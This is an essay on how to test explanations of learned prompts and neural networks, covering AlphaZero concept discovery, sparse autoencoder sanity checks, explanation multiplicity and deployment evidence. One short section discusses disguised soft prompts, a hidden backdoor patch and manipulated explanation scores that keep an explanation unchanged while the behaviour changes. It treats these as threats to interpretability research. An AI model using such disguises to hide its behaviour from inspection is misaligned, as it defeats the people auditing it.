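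They generalise this into what they call an inductive bias probe, which tests how a model extrapolates from little data. A theory assigns every input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$. In the board game Othello, for instance, two sequences of moves that produce the same position have the same state. The experimenter fits the model to many small artificial datasets $D$ in which the answer depends only on the state, and compares its predictions $\hat m_D$ for pairs of new inputs. In the simplest case, with yes-or-no answers, the two measures are

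$$R = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$D_{\mathrm{IB}} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

A model that has learned the theory should score high on both $R$ and $D_{\mathrm{IB}}$, because it treats equal states alike and distinguishes different ones. A model that always gave the same answer would have a perfect $R$ but a $D_{\mathrm{IB}}$ of zero. The Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the board itself, which makes sense for models trained to predict the next move.

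The loss also gave the orbit model no reason to learn about force. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, which is tiny compared with the sun's, so each planet follows a fixed ellipse, as Kepler described long before Newton explained why. Continuing that ellipse at the right speed is enough to predict every orbit in the training data. More data doesn't seem to help. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion training tokens, and treats the reason as an open question.

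An explanation can be faithful to a model without being enough for discovery. A completely faithful explanation of the orbit model would describe a collection of rules of thumb. It would help anyone deciding whether to use the model for a new task, but a physicist would learn nothing about gravity from it.

How much this matters depends on what people want to learn. Birdwatchers can identify a certain blackbird by its red wing patch, even though the patch doesn't explain what makes the bird a separate species. Prompt-CAM only has to find a reliable difference like this. A visual sign that predicts the course of a cancer could also help doctors before anyone knows why it works. Posner and colleagues are looking for mechanisms, and their objection applies most strongly to claims about causes, such as which gene controls which or what makes a tumour spread.

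They conclude that developers cannot simply extract explanatory structure after training, but must encourage it during training. They propose a type of model designed to do that, so they stand to benefit if extraction fails. The failures they list are real, but a few failures can't show that extraction never works, and it seems to have worked in chess.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned entirely by playing against itself and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in its network that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including former and current world champions. They didn't use learned prompts, but they also had to turn vectors into knowledge.

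Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. The researchers compared the line of play it preferred with worse lines from the same search. They assumed that some concept made the difference and looked for the simplest vector $v$ that would fit:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ge v\cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's internal activity at step $t$ of the preferred line and of a worse line. Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, pushes most of those entries to zero. For concepts that help by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

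At this stage a vector is no more trustworthy than the concept lists for soft prompts, so Schut and colleagues had first calibrated the method on concepts with known labels before the real search. On positions reserved for testing, the inequalities held 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that many human concepts can be recovered from the network.

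The search for unknown concepts used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed on the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one under the standard rating formula. The disagreements therefore pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late.

Each candidate concept then had to pass a teaching test. As the student, the researchers used an earlier version of the network that chose AlphaZero's preferred move in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. Because training on any of AlphaZero's games might help, they also trained a control student on random positions from those games. Students learned the concept's positions much faster from examples of the concept than from random positions. According to the study's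 earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), this stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidate vectors. It kept a vector only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both tests. The novelty test used a sample of 17,184 positions from each source, so it can't prove that no human player ever had the idea.

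Finally, the grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. In one published example, most players would capture a pawn to press the attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage.

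These results are convincing mainly because a concept could fail at many points, and nearly all of them did. The researchers also didn't have to rely on names for the concepts, which they say are hard to label without oversimplifying. They describe the one in the example only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. The grandmasters learned from examples and were tested on whether they could apply what they had learned to positions they hadn't seen. People rating how natural the concepts looked would probably have rejected that queen retreat.

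The evidence from the grandmasters is weaker than that from the student networks because there were only four grandmasters, and the study compares them with their own earlier performance. Some of their improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style, which the study controlled for in the networks by using random positions.

The objection of Posner and colleagues is also unusually easy to answer for chess. A chess concept only has to fit the rules of the game, and every game AlphaZero played tested its concepts under those rules. A plan that wins against strong opposition is a good plan. A classifier of prostate tissue is not tested against the disease in this way. It learns to reproduce the grades that pathologists gave, so its accuracy can show at most that its grades match theirs.

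### What a confirmed trait would need

In the work described here, no learned prompt revealed a new trait that other people then confirmed independently. The blackbird's patch was already in the field guide, and the fish features and prostate concepts also rest on existing knowledge. The specialist literature on some group of animals may contain such a case, but neither Chowdhury and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues claim one.

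Prompt-CAM could supply the first step towards one. It already has a version that compares two classes at a time, and its collections include 100 species of moth. A researcher could pick two moths that specialists often confuse and write down the difference that the maps suggest, such as a notch in a pale band on the forewing, before looking at further specimens. Writing it down first prevents the kind of later reinterpretation that the lumen score allows.

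The researcher could then use the teaching test from Schut and colleagues. Two groups of students would learn to tell the moths apart using the same photographs, with the suggested region marked for one group and a random region of the same size marked for the other. If marking the notch helps, the group shown the notch should do better on new photographs.

An entomologist would measure the notch on museum specimens from other regions to confirm that the moths themselves differ, not just the photographs. The entomologist would not know which species the researcher expects to have the notch. DNA could identify each specimen's species, since a label based on appearance might already depend on the wing pattern.

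For prostate cancer, the equivalent of DNA would be patient outcomes. A model trained to predict whether the cancer returns, instead of its grade, could in principle pick up a sign that pathologists don't use. The sign would still have to predict the outcome among patients with the same Gleason grade, on slides from a hospital that stains and scans tissue differently.

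## Comparing the tests of whether a model uses a concept

Measuring moths in a museum can confirm that a trait exists, but showing that a classifier used it requires experiments on the classifier. Researchers have tested some methods much more rigorously than others. In the table, "passed" means only that a published result supports the explanation.

| Method | Content of the explanation | Passed | Failed | Apparently untested |
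|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-word reading | One word per prompt vector | No test of use | Substitution; prompts with the same words do different tasks | Removing single vectors |
| Readable prompts (iPrompt) | A sentence that is itself the prompt | Human ratings; comparison with false descriptions in arithmetic | Film-review prompts work without describing the task | Deleting or reversing parts of the sentence |
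| InSPEcT | The task, its labels and suspicious words | Comparison with untrained prompts; biased words accompany biased answers | Omits labels that the model uses | Substitution; removal; planted shortcuts |
| Trained translator | The task's instruction or labels | Substitution, in part (32% of performance) | Invents some labels | Removal; planted shortcuts |
| Self-description of a learned word | A synonym or an instruction | Substitution (83% of the gap on average) | Some high-scoring descriptions are probably false | Removal; unrelated instructions as a control |
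| Concept decomposition | Weights for named phrases | Similar accuracy with the rebuilt prompt | Rebuilt prompt gives different answers in at least one setting | Irrelevant phrases as a control; removing one phrase |
| IVPT | Image regions with importance scores | Human naming and ratings; random noise | Some "leg" regions mark a branch | Hiding a region; replacing one prompt |
| Part-prototype networks | Matches with training patches | Changes outside the box, after retraining | Optimised noise; compression shortcut; car photographs as prototypes | Apparently no single network has had every test |
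| Prompt-CAM | Attention maps for each species | Removing highlighted pixels; one edited picture | No clear failure | Editing parts that the map leaves dark |

Part-prototype networks have the most recorded failures largely because researchers have attacked them the most, so the number of failures is a poor guide to which method deserves trust. Researchers who explain prompts in words mostly test whether the words are enough to produce the behaviour. They almost never test whether the model needs what the words describe.

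According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, replacing a soft prompt with the nearest words loses all of its performance gain. Ramati and colleagues warn that InSPEcT's descriptions don't necessarily get the model to answer with the right labels, so a substitution test could reject an accurate description.

Human agreement can rule out a name that only one researcher would choose, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, it can't establish faithfulness. The other tests all involve changing something and rerunning the model.

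### Enough but not needed

In an invented example, a soft prompt makes a frozen language model sort customers' emails into urgent and not urgent. Accuracy is 90% with the prompt and 60% without it. An explanation method produces the description "look for a deadline", and when researchers give the model those words instead of the soft prompt, accuracy is 84%. They then put the soft prompt back, find the direction in the model's internal activity that represents deadlines, and hold the activity along that direction at its average value for every email. Accuracy is then 88%.

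$$\text{restored by the description} = \frac{84-60}{90-60} = 80\% \qquad \text{lost without the concept} = \frac{90-88}{90-60} \approx 7\%$$

The model performs almost as well when it can't use deadlines. Looking for deadlines is therefore probably not how the model sorts these emails with this prompt, even though it is a good way to sort them. A paper that reported only the substitution would count this description as a success.

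The 84% accuracy shows that the description conveys something useful, but not that the model behaves the same way with it as with the soft prompt. With two classes, the two prompts could disagree on anywhere from 6 to 26 of every 100 emails. The researchers should count these disagreements and test a false description of the same form. If "look for a greeting" reaches 81%, then most of the improvement came from asking the model for a verdict, and mentioning deadlines added only three points.

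The 88% left after removing deadlines alone also needs checking. The prompt may make the model respond to both deadlines and angry wording, and urgent emails usually contain both. Suppose that removing anger alone leaves 87%, and removing both leaves 64%. The separate losses are two and three points but the joint loss is 26, so the model could rely on either signal when the other was removed, and "look for a deadline" described only one of them. If removing both had left 85%, most of the prompt's effect would have to come from something nobody has identified yet.

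*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in this field, calls the first situation overdetermination. Several causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one may change nothing. The paper distinguishes this from underspecification, where several explanations fit the observations because they are too few or too coarse. More targeted interventions, such as removing deadlines and anger together, help with overdetermination. For underspecification, the paper recommends restricting which explanations are allowed.

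### Removal can break the model

Removing a concept can also exaggerate how much the model uses it, because removal may put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. For example, a photograph of a bird with a grey hole in it is visibly abnormal. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a less visible case of this problem among neurons, the individual values a model computes inside its layers.

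Yavuz gave a small Qwen3 model questions about capitals with two possible answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, and searched for 12 neurons whose removal would most reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero cut that preference by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and the effects carried over to rephrased questions and to ten new ones. Most readers would conclude that these neurons store information about capitals.

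Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions. If the neurons carried information about France, values from a question about Sweden should have weakened the model's preference for the right answer, but that preference barely changed. The neurons have nearly the same values for every question. Their typical size is 2.53 and they typically vary by 0.12, so setting them to zero moves them about 20 times further than they normally vary. Zeroing them had removed a near-constant signal that later layers depend on, and there was no sign that it removed any information about Paris.

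The same mistake is easy to make with a learned prompt. If accuracy collapses when someone deletes a prompt vector or sets it to zero, the model needs something in that position, but it may not need the concept. A fairer test is to replace the vector with the corresponding one from another picture or from a prompt for a related task.

But swapping can also disrupt the model. In a second study, Yavuz used questions that the model has to answer in two steps. For example, to reach the answer "Scar", it first has to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the main character made the model prefer "Simba". This kind of switch worked for 28 of 32 question chains across three small models, and never with random neurons. But values from an unrelated chain also reduced the preference for the right answer, typically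 by 85% to 92%. Part of the effect was therefore disruption, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons stand only for Simba.

### Explanations of models that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends the same control for AI, which is to apply an interpretability method to a system that can't contain the mechanism the method is meant to find. If the results look just as convincing there, then convincing results from that method aren't evidence that a model contains the mechanism.

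*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features. The researchers took language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which words in a text activate that feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, which shows that the test can produce low scores.

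The descriptions of the random models may still be accurate. A random network scrambles the embedding of "cat" in a consistent way, so some direction inside it may respond to "cat" and little else, and "responds to the word cat" would then describe that direction correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. They claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find anything more in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess models where trained weights gave clearly better results than random ones, so a method can pass this control.

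A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their features, and partly random ones scored 0.87. For picking out known concepts, the scores were 0.72 and 0.69. For targeted edits to the model's behaviour, they were 0.72 and 0.73. This last result is the most surprising, because an intervention that works is usually the best evidence for an explanation, and here it didn't distinguish trained autoencoders from partly random ones.

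One of these baselines was only partly random, because its feature vectors could move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Training could therefore put up to 36% of a vector's squared length in a new, possibly useful direction. The same study's tests on artificial data are stronger evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues knew the true features. In the more realistic of two settings, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

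The control needs some adjustment for learned prompts. InSPEcT can't run on a randomised language model, because such a model can't write a description. Researchers could instead shuffle the labels of the film reviews and train a soft prompt on the result. The reviews and the answer words, "positive" and "negative", would stay the same, but the labels would no longer depend on the reviews. If InSPEcT still described this prompt as a sentiment classifier, its description of a working prompt would be weak evidence of what that prompt had learned to do. For IVPT, researchers could randomise the transformer's layers and then train the prototypes as usual. If the random transformer still produced tidy maps of heads and wings, that would be strong evidence that the tidiness comes from the training terms that reward it.

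### Keeping the explanation while changing the behaviour

A more adversarial test keeps the explanation the same while changing the model's behavior as much as possible. Khashabi and colleagues' disguised soft prompts are the clearest success of this kind, and Baniecki and Biecek's hidden corner patch is the visual counterpart. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes experiments that did the reverse, altering an input so that the map explaining the model's output changed arbitrarily while the output stayed the same.

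If a determined attack fails, that is some evidence that the explanation limits what the model can be doing, though a stronger attack might still succeed. How much a successful attack matters depends on who made the prompt. A developer inspecting their own prompt can mostly worry about accidents, but a customer buying one from a stranger has to assume that someone may have attempted such an attack.

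Evaluation scores can also be manipulated. Hsia and colleagues raised two standard scores, one for whether the highlighted input is enough and one for whether it is needed, without changing the model's predictions or explanations (cited in Mahale, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity*). A model could in principle achieve this by treating inputs with parts removed differently from whole ones, which is also a reason to make removals look as natural as possible.

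### More than one explanation can pass

Even if an explanation passes all of these tests, a different one may do equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet et al., 2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or as "the first input is 1 and the second isn't, or the other way round".

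The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that gave all the right answers. On average, each could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 for those with five.

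Large models might allow fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. They accept that toy networks may be unrepresentative, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate it.

Yavuz provides a partial answer from small but real language models, by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Copying a few neurons was usually enough to change the answer, and four were enough for the *Lion King* question in one model. In 17 of the 28 question chains where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was stronger.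 It may therefore be less common when a model is confident, but Yavuz chose the dividing line after inspecting some of the results and presents the pattern as exploratory.

People who only want to predict a model's answers can ignore most of this. Either XOR recipe will do for them, because the two agree on all four possible inputs. The choice matters to someone who wants to edit the model. Disabling the step that detects "both are 1" will make the network answer 1 when both inputs are 1, but only if the network uses the first recipe, because the second has no such step. Similarly, a developer who wants to stop a bird classifier from relying on branches by deleting one prototype needs to know which explanation is true of the network, not just which ones fit its answers.

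### Flaws found and flaws missed

An explanation that reveals a flaw can be useful even if the method behind it is unreliable, because the developer can check for the flaw directly, for instance by showing the shark classifier a shark out of water. Holtzman and Tan (2025) similarly defend prompting as a research method in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that claims that come from trying out prompts are easy to test with similar prompts, in other contexts or on other models. In one of their examples, researchers varied the direction of a task and found that a language model could decode text written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with it.

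It doesn't matter where a suspicion about a model comes from, as long as developers check it independently. If only one in five of InSPEcT's warnings pointed to a real shortcut and each took ten minutes to check, most developers would still want them. Holtzman and Tan might reply that developers could have found the same shortcuts by trying inputs, since in their view interpretability has so far largely confirmed hypotheses that people already had. That is a fair objection, and a study could settle it by giving one team the explanations and another team the same number of hours without them, then counting the real flaws each team finds.

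A clean explanation gives the developer nothing comparable to check. To see how little it can mean, suppose that 20% of learned prompts rely on a harmful shortcut, and that an explanation method raises the alarm for 40% of those and for 10% of sound prompts. (These numbers are invented.) If the method raises no alarm, the chance that the prompt has a shortcut is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.6}{0.2\times 0.6 + 0.8\times 0.9} \approx 14\%$$

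A clean explanation lowers the risk only from 20% to 14%. An alarm raises it to 50%, and a direct test can then settle the question. If the method caught 95% of shortcuts instead of 40%, a clean explanation would lower the risk to about 1.4%. The value of a clean explanation therefore depends almost entirely on the detection rate, and none of the methods in the table has a published detection rate for realistic hidden flaws.

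Planting shortcuts in a model and counting how many the method finds would give an estimate of its detection rate. The estimate would probably be too high, because people plant the flaws they can imagine. Some kinds of explanation also can't show certain flaws at all. For example, a box around a wing can't show that a model relies on JPEG compression. The detection rate for such flaws is close to zero, however faithful the explanation is otherwise.

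### Evidence for a deployment decision

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", and European law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. Mahale tested whether circuit discovery, which looks for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, could supply such documents. The standard was that two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model should file compatible statements.

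The test used GPT-2 small and a task in which the model completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all of them drawn from published implementations, and 7,561 produced a statement. Two such combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to the late ones. Making everyone use the same evaluation measure only brought the disagreement down to 59.4%. Mahale proposes accepting such evidence only if

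$$\pi^{*} \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the share of the most common statement and $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even a lenient $\alpha$ of 0.2 requires a share of 80%, about twice what the study found.

This result comes from one small, old model on one task, and more than half of the combinations produced no statement. Some published settings may also be bad, in which case their disagreement with the good ones would not be very informative. But the criterion is worth applying to learned prompts. InSPEcT would be a good first candidate, since Kongsomjit and colleagues found its descriptions so sensitive to the choice of layers. Agreement isn't enough, though, because two analysts who read a soft prompt as its nearest words will almost always agree, and they may both be completely wrong.

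The company in the earlier example, which wants to use a learned prompt to rank job applicants, mostly needs test results rather than explanations. It needs error rates for each group of applicants, measured on résumés from employers that had no part in the training data, and results for pairs of résumés that differ in one detail, such as a name or a gap in employment. An explanation can help by suggesting which details to vary.

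If the company also wants to rely on what an explanation leaves out, it needs to know how often the method finds biases that an outside team has planted in prompts for the same model, and how often it reports biases that aren't there. The planted biases should include some that the team has tried to hide. If, according to the explanation, the model uses a concept such as "relevant experience", the company should count how many rankings change when the model gets only that concept, and how many change when realistic substitutes replace it. It should repeat both experiments with an irrelevant concept, and have a second analyst redo the work with other reasonable settings.

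None of the methods in the table has this evidence. Until one does, an explanation may justify delaying a deployment, but a reassuring one shouldn't count for much in deciding to deploy. Even with this evidence, the company would have to run the tests again whenever the supplier updates the model, because a learned prompt works only through the frozen model it was trained for, and the same vectors may do something else in the updated one.
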